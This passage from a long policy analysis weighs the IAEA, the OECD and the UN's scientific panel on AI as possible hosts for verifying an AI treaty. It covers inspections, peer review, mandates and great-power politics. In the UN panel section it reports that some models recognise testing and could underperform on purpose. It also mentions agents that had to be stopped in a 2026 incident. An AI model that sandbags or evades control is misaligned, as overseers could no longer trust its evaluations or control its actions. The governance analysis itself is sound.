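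IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, on which a laboratory can find particles of enriched uranium years after the work stopped. This is one of their best tools, but it would not work for AI training. A forbidden training run leaves logs, which the operator can delete, and a record of electricity use, from which inspectors can learn little about what the electricity was for.

Finally, analysts assess the state as a whole about once a year. According to Krawec, they compare three kinds of information: what the state reports, what the agency collects in the field, and everything else, including public sources and what states volunteer about one another. A government that wants to hide something has to keep its account consistent with all three.

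This last step contains the tools that need no measurement of nuclear material, of which Krawec thinks most highly of the Open Source Information System. Twice a day, software adds news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts to a database. It tags each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and an AI model estimates the item's relevance. Each analyst covers certain countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day discarding irrelevant items and correcting the tags.

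An AI version could track model releases, patents and hardware shipments. Krawec rates it as highly feasible because researchers could build it without asking any state or company. It might help an inspector decide where to look, but it would not find a well-hidden training run on its own. If independent researchers can build the most promising tool, they do not need the agency to host it.

### What the agency has that other candidates lack

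The best argument for the IAEA is that the United States, China and Russia all belong to it and still take part, whereas the network of safety institutes includes neither China nor Russia. The American energy secretary and the head of Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, both spoke at the agency's General Conference in September 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. The agency also has support in an American administration that dislikes most international organizations. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series* that the administration had sorted such bodies into three groups and put the agency among those it liked.

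The IAEA's legal position might also help. In the United Nations' *Interactive dialogue with Mr. Rafael Mariano Grossi*, Grossi described the agency as closely related to the UN but not part of the UN system. China wants AI oversight within a UN framework and the United States distrusts the UN, so an organization with that status could conceivably suit both.

The agency also has laboratories, a few hundred inspectors, rules for handling secrets, and experience of getting people into places where they are barely welcome. It has kept a permanent team at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, on the front line in Ukraine, since September 2022. No AI safety institute has run a comparable operation. Grossi told the Council on Foreign Relations that some 35 rotations of staff had served at the plant by April 2026 and that the agency had negotiated five local ceasefires so that engineers could repair power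 lines.

The agency can also inspect countries that would refuse a rival's inspectors. Grossi said that Iran would never accept inspectors from the United States or any other single country, and The Jerusalem Post quoted his claim that only the agency could guarantee "absolute impartiality" there. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is hard to think of another organization that both Iran and the United States would trust to carry out the inspections.

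However, the agency has had little practice at demanding answers from the United States or China, which weakens the argument from membership. Those two would be the main countries under inspection in an AI treaty. The NPT recognizes both, along with Russia, as nuclear-weapon states and does not oblige them to accept safeguards, though all three have voluntarily offered some civilian facilities. The agency therefore mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and the great powers mostly use its findings.

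### Mandate, money and staff

The agency's founding Statute is about atomic energy. It lets the agency apply safeguards to an arrangement between states if the parties ask, or to a single state's activities "in the field of atomic energy" if that state asks. A reactor that powers a data center would qualify, but the Statute is hard to read as covering the data center's chips.

States could amend the Statute, but an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference, and then two-thirds of all members have to accept it through their own constitutional procedures. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board of Governors, but 25 years later too few members had accepted it for it to take effect. An AI amendment could move faster if the great powers pushed for it, but anyone relying on the agency to shorten the lead time should allow for a long wait.

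Even nuclear work needs permission. The Korea Times (2026) reported that when the United States and Iran were close to a deal in June 2026, Grossi said he would have to ask his Board before the agency could verify it. He does stretch his authority when he thinks he can. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that if he had asked the Board to approve his first wartime trip to Ukraine, he would still be waiting. A director general willing to act this way could probably hold a workshop on AI verification or lend a few experts to someone else's project, but the member states would have to approve the money for a standing AI program with its own budget line.

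The agency has little money to spare. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and well over a third of that pays for safeguards. Brundage expects each of the world's ten largest data centers to cost several billion dollars, which is more than the agency's budget for several years. A verifier doesn't need to be as rich as the companies it inspects, but the agency would have to compete with them for engineers while paying international civil service salaries.

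The agency would have to hire nearly all the AI experts it needed. It uses AI to sort news articles, which takes far less expertise than detecting a forged training log. Some of its other specialists could adapt more easily. Grossi said the agency had estimated the damage to bombed Iranian sites from satellite images and calculations of how much the structures could withstand. Krawec proposes research into whether radar and thermal images could reveal how a data center is operating, and the agency's image analysts would be well placed to advise on this.

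Despite these limits, a new organization could hire former IAEA inspectors and adapt their manuals without an amendment or a vote in Vienna. That looks like the quickest way to use the agency's expertise. It would suit a purpose-built inspectorate, which a study from Uppsala favors, and any of the existing candidates equally well.

### Nuclear crises come first

Grossi told UN diplomats in April that the agency had become a field operation, though "it was never meant to be that". Besides the mission in Ukraine, it has to deal with Iran, which had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in the summer of 2025. That stockpile contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which fits Grossi's estimate that it would be enough for about a dozen warheads.

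Since then, the agency has focused much of its attention on getting inspectors back into Iran. In September 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported progress in technical talks with Iran. War broke out again in early 2026, and in April Grossi said that inspectors had still not been able to return to the bombed sites at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz. In June he welcomed an accord between Iran and the United States that recognized the agency's "indispensable role", according to UN Geneva's *Iran-US accord* (2026). By mid-September, however, the agency had done no verification on the ground in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June.

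The people who would have to supervise a new program on AI are busy with something more urgent, and they will be busier still if a comprehensive deal with Iran takes hold. The delay is also a warning to plan for lead time, because an AI verification body can be entirely ready and still wait months for access. The agency had the staff, the equipment, long experience with the sites and, by June, an accord that recognized its role, but it still could not simply resume work.

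An AI program would also be caught up in the agency's existing political disputes. Grossi says that some countries on the Board side with Iran and that the Russian and Chinese delegates are as divided from the Western ones in Vienna as in New York. He lives with bodyguards because of threats from Iran. A government could hold up a vote on data centers to win concessions on enrichment, or the reverse. For those who care about nuclear safeguards, the greater worry is probably that disputes over AI would disrupt the agency's nuclear work, because the United States currently likes the agency but could turn against it if it asked for access to OpenAI and Anthropic.

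### When inspectors report a violation

The agency can inspect a state, assess the evidence and report the state to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone. States decide how to respond. Wasil gives Iran as an example. After Iranian whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear program, the agency inspected and found a violation, and the Council backed sanctions that helped bring Iran to negotiate. Under the resulting deal, which took effect in 2016, Iran limited its program and accepted extensive inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, mainly because a new administration thought its terms were too generous and its verification too weak.

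That sequence worked for a while because the great powers agreed about Iran. Grossi told the Council on Foreign Relations that they no longer agree about Iran or North Korea, and that he does not expect consensus to return for a long time. He thinks the Security Council can still act case by case, and cites the resolution on a peace plan for Gaza, which China and Russia let pass by abstaining.

Wasil finds the same dependence in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has stronger powers on paper and can start a surprise inspection with 12 hours' notice. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the chemical weapons ban, but Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the organization did not open an official investigation.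 The problem would be worse for an AI treaty because the two countries that matter most both hold vetoes. The treaty would need some other response to a violation, most likely that the other side stops complying too.

Brundage draws a bleaker lesson from Iran, which was being bombed as he wrote. Hardly anyone at the time disputed the agency's main findings about Iran's nuclear program, but its access and credibility had not prevented a war. Governments disagreed instead about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and inspectors are much worse at establishing intentions than at measuring enrichment.

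He expects AI to have its own version of this "last mile" problem. Inspectors could track the ten largest data centers, but tracking the largest thousand would be far harder. It might be harder still to find out whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. He is more optimistic than most about the supply of chips, because most advanced chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on ASML's machines. He thinks this makes computing easier to monitor than nuclear technology.

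### How fast a violation could unfold

The 2016 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond if it broke its promises. Brundage warns that the equivalent period for AI could be hours, minutes or even seconds for some specific but important changes, though he allows that the most dangerous activities may take months.

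Whether inspections at the IAEA's pace would catch AI violations in time probably depends on the kind of violation. A state that wants a secret cluster has to obtain chips, build a data center and connect it to power, which gives intelligence agencies and the people who track chips time to notice. A state that misuses a declared cluster only has to give its chips different instructions. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of weapons-ready material within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. A monthly check would come just too late for a training run that takes 29 days on 100,000 chips, and an annual check would come far too late.

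An AI verifier would therefore need to monitor the largest sites continuously and have the right to act quickly on what it found, so it would have to work faster than the agency does. Brundage suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing. That might make it fast enough, but the United States and China would then have to agree on an auditor that neither suspected the other of tampering with.

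### Whether the agency wants the job

Neither the agency nor Grossi appears to have publicly offered to take on AI verification or declined to do so. Grossi came closest to answering in a July interview, which RIA Novosti ran under a headline saying he had come out against global control of AI (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). His words were milder than the headline. He said he was "not a big supporter" of what some people call AI governance, and doubted that anyone could put the algorithms of Russia, China and the United States into one bag and pretend to govern them. But he also wanted common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading AI companies, as the agency does with Rosatom, to obtain certain minimum guarantees. He did not say who would check those guarantees, though anyone who asks for them will eventually have to.

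Grossi has reason to be vague, because he is running for UN secretary-general and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto him. He came second to Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica in a leaked straw poll on 20 November, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 9th straw poll for next secretary-general* (2026). ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Council had yet to choose. If he wins, he will have more say over AI at the UN than he has had at the IAEA. His successor at the agency would be unlikely to begin by asking a divided Board for permission to inspect data centers.

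## The OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), based in Paris, has 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. Its members include the United States but not China. The OECD is good at getting governments and companies to describe their practices in a form that others can compare. It has no inspectors like the IAEA's or testers like those at the safety institutes.

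The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has asked the OECD to monitor a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Krawec's study of IAEA methods suggests that the OECD's Global Partnership on AI could host research on verification. These are limited roles, and nobody appears to have argued in print that the OECD should be the full predecessor of an AI verification body.

### Shared definitions

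The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call for AI that respects human rights, works safely and has someone accountable for it. They are not legally binding, and their language is too broad to inspect a data center against. But the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them within weeks of their adoption, and the EU's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD.

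A treaty would need narrower definitions than the OECD's definition of an AI system, which covers spam filters as well as frontier models. For instance, negotiators would have to define a single training run, or a developer could split a run of 10^26 operations into ten runs of 10^25 and declare each one separately. OECD committees regularly do this kind of drafting, and they could start before anyone signs a treaty.

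The OECD also defines an AI incident, roughly, as an event in which an AI system causes actual harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. It runs a monitor that finds incidents in news reports, and in 2025 it published a common format for reporting them. The United States and China could use that format for their own arrangement on AI incidents. But because the monitor relies on news reports, as the IAEA's database of them does, it would miss a well-hidden training run.

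### What companies report

The G7's code of conduct came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023. In 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how developers apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire on 20 organizations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* (2025), and launched the final version in February 2025.

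Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that committed at the launch to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025) presented the first 19 reports that April. The total reached 25 by the end of the first round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Slightly fewer than 25 companies reported, because research and educational institutions also submitted reports, as Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) notes.

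The first questionnaire covered seven themes, and Observatorio Global UDLAP notes that organizations answered in narrative form. They described how they identify risks, who is responsible for managing them, what they tell the public about their models and how they label AI-generated content. These answers concern procedures, but a treaty verifier would also need quantities, such as how many chips a company has and how many operations it used to train each model.

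Nobody checks the answers against what the companies do. The OECD publishes them in full under each organization's name, and warns that taking part does not show compliance with any other framework. CADE adds that a listing is not an endorsement or certification. In a September 2025 analysis of the reports, the OECD found that many organizations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems, but this finding relies on the organizations' own accounts.

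The reports still have some value. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) concluded that documenting their practices helped companies both internally and in their dealings with outsiders. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists internal benefits that participants described. If a company has written down who approves a training run, an inspector might later use the report to decide whom to interview. More specific questions would make false answers easier to detect. It is hard to prove that a company's testing is not "rigorous", but an inspector could check the date of a test and whether a named outside group saw the results.

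The OECD is instead broadening the framework. The second version, launched in June 2026, is open to organizations that only deploy AI as well as to those that build it. In its next review, the OECD will analyze the reports that arrived by 1 September. It also invites organizations to update their reports every year (OECD, 2026). More participants may spread good habits, but a verifier would learn more if ten frontier developers answered harder questions.

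The first reports came out about 13 months after the G7 ministers' declaration in March 2024 that led to the request. The OECD could move this quickly because nobody had to give up anything or ratify a treaty.

### How governments grade one another

In peer review, a more demanding method, officials from several states examine another state's laws and how well they work. The OECD uses it for subjects from foreign bribery to development aid. For AI, the most instructive example is probably the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It is separate from the OECD but has its secretariat at OECD headquarters. The task force has reviewed both the United States and China, which are members.

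A review starts months before the on-site visit. The country fills in a questionnaire about its laws and institutions and sends evidence that they work, such as figures on prosecutions and confiscated money. Other countries may comment on how well it has cooperated with them. A team of experts from other governments, usually including lawyers, financial regulators and police or prosecutors, reads all this and decides where to look more closely.

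The team then visits for two or three weeks and interviews ministries, regulators, prosecutors and banks. It drafts a report, the country responds, and outside reviewers check that the team applied the standards the same way other teams do. All the members then debate the report and adopt it by consensus. The published version has 40 grades for the country's laws and 11 for how well its system works in practice. The second set matters because a country can pass a good law without enforcing it.

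Countries with poor grades have to report on their progress. Those with serious weaknesses can end up on a public "grey list", and banks elsewhere tend to treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. This gives finance ministries a strong reason to fix the problems.

Peer review has less influence over a great power. In 2016 the task force gave the United States its lowest grade for finding out who really owns American companies. That review helped lead Congress to pass a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, and the task force raised the grade in 2024. A year later, the Treasury largely undid the change by exempting American companies from the requirement.

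AI reviewers could use the same steps. Suppose the United States and China both promised to require a license for any training run above 10^26 operations. Reviewers could check whether each country had passed a licensing law and whether it covered military laboratories as well as companies. They could ask how many licenses the regulator had refused, read a sample of its files and interview data center operators without government officials present. If the regulator had six employees and had never visited a data center, other governments would learn this from the published report.

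This would verify one kind of treaty obligation, the duty to regulate. It could not show that a country had no hidden computing, because an illegal cluster would not appear in the licensing files. A money-laundering case in Estonia illustrates the risk. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion from foreign customers, much of it suspicious, flowed through the small Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank. The Council of Europe's counterpart to the task force published a review of Estonia in 2014, but it took a whistleblower and then journalists to expose the scale of the problem.

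The timing is also wrong for catching violations. The host country knows the dates of a review long in advance. The task force now aims to review each country about every six years, but a large cluster could reach the limit in this example within about a month.

Governments mostly want to catch money launderers, so reviewers can treat the officials they interview as allies, though these officials may be lazy or short of money. But under an AI treaty, the government itself might be running a secret cluster. Its officials would then have a strong reason to produce files that look in order, and a review that relied on those files could give other states false confidence.

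### The nuclear inspectors of 1957

The OECD once had inspection powers. In the 1950s its predecessor, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, wanted its members to build nuclear facilities together without helping anyone make a bomb. Its Council decided in July 1956 to create a "security control", and 17 governments signed the *Convention on the Establishment of a Security Control* in December 1957. The convention put the organization's new European Nuclear Energy Agency in charge.

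The control applied to joint projects and to materials, equipment and services that the agency supplied. Within those limits, inspectors could go to any place, see any data and question anyone who worked with the controlled material, as far as they needed to account for it. The agency had to warn a government before an inspection but could not reveal which facilities the inspectors would visit. Government officials could accompany the inspectors as long as they did not slow them down. If someone resisted an inspection, the president of a special tribunal had three days to decide whether to issue a warrant.

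The agency could punish a violation by stopping deliveries or demanding its equipment back. Either penalty required a two-thirds vote of its Steering Committee, excluding the accused state. Sweden, which may have been considering nuclear weapons at the time, had argued for a unanimous vote that included the accused (Ozga, 2001, *The Principles of Nuclear Control*). Italy supported the idea, but the other governments recognized it as a way to make sanctions impossible.

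The negotiators had also considered inspecting national nuclear programs. Their experts warned that controls limited to checking records would be "illusory", and thought that inspectors might have to be stationed permanently inside some plants. Most governments were unwilling to go that far. Sweden wanted states only to keep their own records of national projects. The final convention covered those projects only if a government volunteered them.

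The system gave way to others largely because of this narrow scope. Euratom, the nuclear community of six Western European countries, had its own inspectors and covered its members' entire civilian programs. The convention provided for Euratom to carry out the control on its members' territory. The joint projects then lost their central place, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the NEA* dates the end of that phase to the late 1960s. Once a country had accepted IAEA safeguards under the NPT, which took effect in 1970, a second team of inspectors for its joint projects added little.

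The Steering Committee suspended the control's regulations on 14 October 1976 "until further notice". The OECD gives no reason in its published text of the convention. Five days later, the European Commission adopted new safeguards rules for Euratom in *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976). They came into force in January 1977, and the European Commission (1977) explained that the old rules had to change before a 1973 agreement between Euratom and the IAEA could take effect. The dates suggest that the committee suspended the regulations because Euratom and the IAEA had made the control redundant, though this is an inference. Ozga reports that the control functions passed to Euratom or the IAEA, depending on the territory.

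The agency, now called the Nuclear Energy Agency, still has an article on security control in its statute. But it is no longer directly responsible for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to NTI's *Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA)*.

This history gives only limited support to the OECD as a predecessor. It shows that the organization's members can agree on intrusive inspections, even of commercially sensitive plants, but they needed three years to get from the Council's decision to a convention in force, and they were mostly on friendly terms. The agency also did not develop the methods that the IAEA later used. Ozga finds that its negotiators took most of their methods from the IAEA's Statute and from American bilateral agreements.

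The text may be the most useful part that survives. Under it, inspectors had to keep what they learned secret for life, and any member state could prosecute them for a leak, whatever their nationality. Companies could appeal to the tribunal and claim compensation if an inspection caused exceptional damage. Lawyers drafting a model agreement for data centers face the same worries about commercial secrets and could adapt the secrecy and compensation clauses now.

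### Working without China

The OECD's membership is awkward for verification but useful for some of the preparation. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are all members and together host much of the supply chain for advanced chips, though Taiwan, home of TSMC, is not a member. The OECD could develop a common format for production and sales records, so that a future verifier would not have to reconcile several national systems before it could start counting chips. This would save time if bad records were delaying the first declarations.

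China can belong to bodies the OECD hosts without joining the OECD itself, as it does with the Financial Action Task Force. Russia, also a non-member, joined the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency in 2013, and NTI records several cooperation agreements between that agency and Chinese nuclear authorities. A new AI body could also admit countries outside the OECD.

China might still refuse to join. It had strong reasons to join the task force because its standards already shaped access to the world's banks. No AI body has comparable leverage, and China can hold out for a body within the UN. China would be more likely to join if it could help write the standards from the start, which the OECD's members may not want to allow.

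The OECD could test peer review of AI laws with a small trial. The trial would need officials willing to spend two weeks explaining their rules to foreign reviewers, but it would not need access to chips or model weights. The United States would have to let Chinese officials help grade its AI laws, as it already does for its money-laundering laws.

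## The UN's scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who review AI research for the United Nations. It is the only usual candidate inside the UN, where China wants AI oversight to take place. It is also the least like an inspectorate, because its members assess evidence that others have collected.

### Mandate and members

Governments agreed to create the panel in September 2024 and settled its terms 11 months later in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under that resolution, the panel issues assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It writes one summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. The reports should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The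 panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and other groups.

The Secretary-General recommends the panel's 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Members must disclose conflicts of interest and serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The members include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

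The resolution provides no new money, so the UN supports the panel from existing resources. Governments, companies and foundations can also contribute voluntarily if they do so publicly. In its first report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and names 21 people in the secretariat, including three who help with drafting, three on communications and two on fundraising and logistics. These resources are enough to produce reports but would not pay for a pilot data center.

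The panel also has to stay out of military matters. A June draft of the resolution (UN, 2025) applied the words "non-military domain" only to the broader agreement behind the panel. A draft circulated on 17 July (UN, 2025) applied the limit to the panel's own activities as well, and the General Assembly kept it. The panel could probably still study how to tell one use of a data center from another, since the methods don't depend on who owns the model. But it would struggle to justify studying how inspectors could enter a classified site, and the United States and China are likely to be most suspicious of each other's classified work.

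The General Assembly will review the panel in the session that opens in September 2027 and may decide then whether to continue it. Guterres, the panel's main champion, will have left office by then.

### The vote on the panel's membership

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote on the 40 proposed members on 12 February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Russia, China and many American allies voted in favor, according to the Inquirer.

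The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's summary of the meeting. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Inquirer quoted her as saying that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the selection of members had not been transparent.

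Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain asked the panel to publish its rules for writing reports and handling disagreements. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries develop and use AI, as a core issue. The UN summary doesn't mention any delegate asking for work on verification.

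### The first publications

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. One of its main findings is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can recognize when someone is testing them, and could do badly on purpose. The panel wants testers to examine the whole system that people use, including its tools and surroundings, instead of the model alone. It calls the institutions that could assess models independently "embryonic".

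The panel's report has only one sentence about "AI verification". The panel defines this as assessing whether AI systems function as intended, and calls it an open challenge. That definition is much closer to evaluation than to checking compliance with a treaty. The report does not discuss how to inspect a data center.

Some of the facts the panel collects would still help a verifier. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%, so an agreement between the two could cover about 90% of that computing power. ASML, TSMC and the chip designer Nvidia each control at least 80% of the market for their step in the supply chain.

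The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September. The brief assessed July's incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face and concluded that stopping those agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. According to the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. This independence probably helped the panel publish within about two months of the incident.

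### Assessing evidence and gathering it

The panel's figures for the largest clusters cover only known ones. The panel took them from a list that researchers compiled from the information they could find, so the list would omit any cluster that a state had successfully hidden.

Suppose someone published satellite images of a suspected secret data center and claimed that it held 100,000 chips. The panel could compare outside estimates of the site's power supply and judge how strongly they supported the claim. It could not enter the building, read the chips' serial numbers or make the owner produce purchase records. It has no staff to send and no laboratory to examine a suspicious chip.

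A scientific assessment can combine many imperfect studies to support a general conclusion, such as that some models behave differently during tests. But a verifier has to reach a conclusion about one data center during one period, and studies of other data centers will not make up for a missing log. Readers trust a scientific review partly because they can look up its sources, whereas inspectors often have to withhold evidence to protect the host's secrets. The panel's founding resolution gives it no power to demand documents and no system for keeping them confidential.

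The panel therefore cannot prepare for verification by practicing it. Of the five kinds of preparation, it can help with technical methods and perhaps with trust between rivals, but it can do almost nothing about legal authority or access to sites.

### Definitions, methods and a working group

Writing definitions is the most natural job for the panel. "Verification" needs one, because Guterres uses the word for verifying risks, the panel for verifying that AI systems work, and arms-control specialists for verifying that states comply. Measurements need definitions even more. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips for 250 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.16 × 10^26 operations. If the parties assume that the chips achieve 40% of full speed, the run used about 8.6 × 10^25 operations and stays below a cap of 10^26. If they assume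 50%, it used about 1.1 × 10^26 and exceeds the cap. An expert group could publish standard assumptions for each type of chip, and rules for when operators should measure the real figure instead.

The panel could help with thresholds in the same way. It could tell governments which existing models a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 would cover, how many data centers inspectors would have to watch in each case, and how quickly better training methods would make the threshold obsolete. Governments would then choose the threshold themselves, since the panel's mandate would not let it tell them which one to adopt.

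In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, and expects the wording to shape policy for years. Similarly, if a treaty's definition of a training run does not identify who is responsible for it, the developer, the cloud provider and the owner of the chips could each claim that one of the others should have declared it.

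The panel could also judge which verification methods are ready. Harack and colleagues conclude that existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, but a government may want more than one research team's opinion. The panel could sort methods by the evidence behind them, separating ideas on paper from devices that have worked in a laboratory and devices that have survived a serious attempt to defeat them. The panel can only synthesize existing research, so its first review of verification hardware might mostly list experiments that nobody has done, which would still be useful to anyone deciding what to fund.

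A technical working group could do this work. The resolution allows the panel to create working groups "as needed", without seeking approval, and to consult outside experts informally, so it could bring in chip engineers and former inspectors. During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended that each working group publish a report, an update six months later and special reports on urgent topics. Nobody appears to have publicly proposed a group on verification. The panel's list of possible future briefs includes the environment, child safety, courts and financial markets, but the panel also says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

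### Why the panel might be worth using

Every UN member, including the many that do not belong to the OECD or the network of safety institutes, can nominate experts to the panel, question its co-chairs and use its reports. This is fairer, and it could also help with verification. If an agreement ever covered data centers outside the United States and China, the countries hosting them would be more likely to accept methods they had helped choose.

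Unlike the safety institutes and the OECD, the panel also already has American, Chinese and Russian experts working on the same documents. Fudan University, in Shanghai, praised the preliminary report because experts from different countries had very quickly reached a high degree of consensus on several core issues. Agreeing that tests are inadequate is far easier than agreeing that a particular device is secure, but by finishing one report together, the experts have at least learned how to discuss their disagreements.

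Guterres has gone further than anyone else in connecting the panel with verification. According to Xinhua, he said in November that the panel and the Global Dialogue were the means of agreeing on common methods to verify risks and common baselines for frontier AI. He also wants independent oversight, but he did not suggest that the panel should provide it, and supporters of the panel need not claim that it should.

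Almost 17 months passed between the decision to create the panel and the appointment of its first members. A government that wanted a UN expert group on verification could avoid most of that delay by giving the job to the panel's existing members.

### American opposition and part-time members

The United States cannot veto General Assembly decisions, so a majority could ask the panel to study verification despite American objections. However, the study would be of limited use if the US government ignored it. The panel's two American members serve as individuals and cannot commit their government. A working group would also need help from engineers at American national laboratories and chip companies, who might hesitate to join a project that the White House opposed.

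The panel's members have other jobs. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that four of the 40 work mainly for big American technology companies. Their knowledge is useful, but they would have a conflict of interest if they helped decide how intrusively to inspect those companies. The workload is a problem for all the members. To finish the preliminary report in about three months, the panel met once in person for three days and more than 60 times online, or over four times a week. A few members could keep that up for a special project, but designing and testing verification equipment would take years of full-time work.

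The panel has reached consensus quickly so far, partly because its members only have to affirm "broad" agreement with the preliminary report and need not endorse every point. Oweke adds that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. The vague wording could lead to disputes over procedure once a report affects someone's interests. Consensus on a measurement rule would have to be more exact than consensus on a general finding, because a treaty cannot use a rule that half the experts interpret differently.

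### Findings with consequences

The panel would probably become less credible if its findings triggered enforcement. For example, a treaty might require all large training runs to stop once the panel found that models had reached a certain level of ability. That finding could cost companies billions of dollars and change the balance of power between the United States and China. Governments would fight over appointments, and companies would commission studies to influence the panel's review. Members would know the consequences of each possible finding, and readers would wonder whether this had affected their judgment.

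Governments and journalists already question the panel's neutrality, though much less is at stake than in verification. The United States has criticized the selection process, and Ukraine has criticized a member. Four days after the brief on the OpenAI incident came out, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The allegation may have little bearing on the panel's science, but a state facing sanctions would bring it up.

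Oweke describes the underlying problem as balancing political legitimacy with scientific credibility. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped shape, but scientists need to be free to report unwelcome evidence. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted a modest link between governments and the panel, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence and largely got their way. If the panel's findings could stop a training run, governments would have a strong reason to demand the right to approve those findings, and the panel would lose the speed that now makes it useful.

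A treaty could avoid much of this by letting the panel set methods but not judge individual cases. The panel would publish the rule for counting operations before anyone knew whom it would hurt, and a separate inspectorate would apply it to particular data centers. Governments would still lobby over the rules, but no state could accuse the panel of ruling against it.

### The report that began outside the UN

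In November 2023 Britain, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a scientific review of AI outside the UN, which became the International AI Safety Report. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the review worked. Bengio led the writing and had full editorial control. An advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record dissent, as the Irish representative did, finding the tone "excessively negative". The review covered only general-purpose AI and its risks, and relied on published sources.

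The British-led process produced an interim report in six months, while the UN took about 21 months to go from deciding to create its panel to a preliminary report. The British process was faster because one government set the rules and provided the staff. The British AI Security Institute still ran the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The UN panel cites that edition repeatedly, including for its warning that safety now depends largely on developers' goodwill. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the British-led report, also co-chairs the UN panel.

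Pouget and colleagues had recommended two separate processes. The UN would spend several years on each broad report and involve governments deeply, while independent scientists would write a faster annual report on advanced AI, perhaps hosted by the safety institutes or the OECD. They warned that a purely scientific process under the UN might dilute the material on risk without gaining much political legitimacy. The panel the UN created is fairly close to the design they warned against. By the same reasoning, a small group outside the UN could develop verification methods quickly, and the panel could review them later, when more countries needed to accept them.

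### What the climate panel prepared

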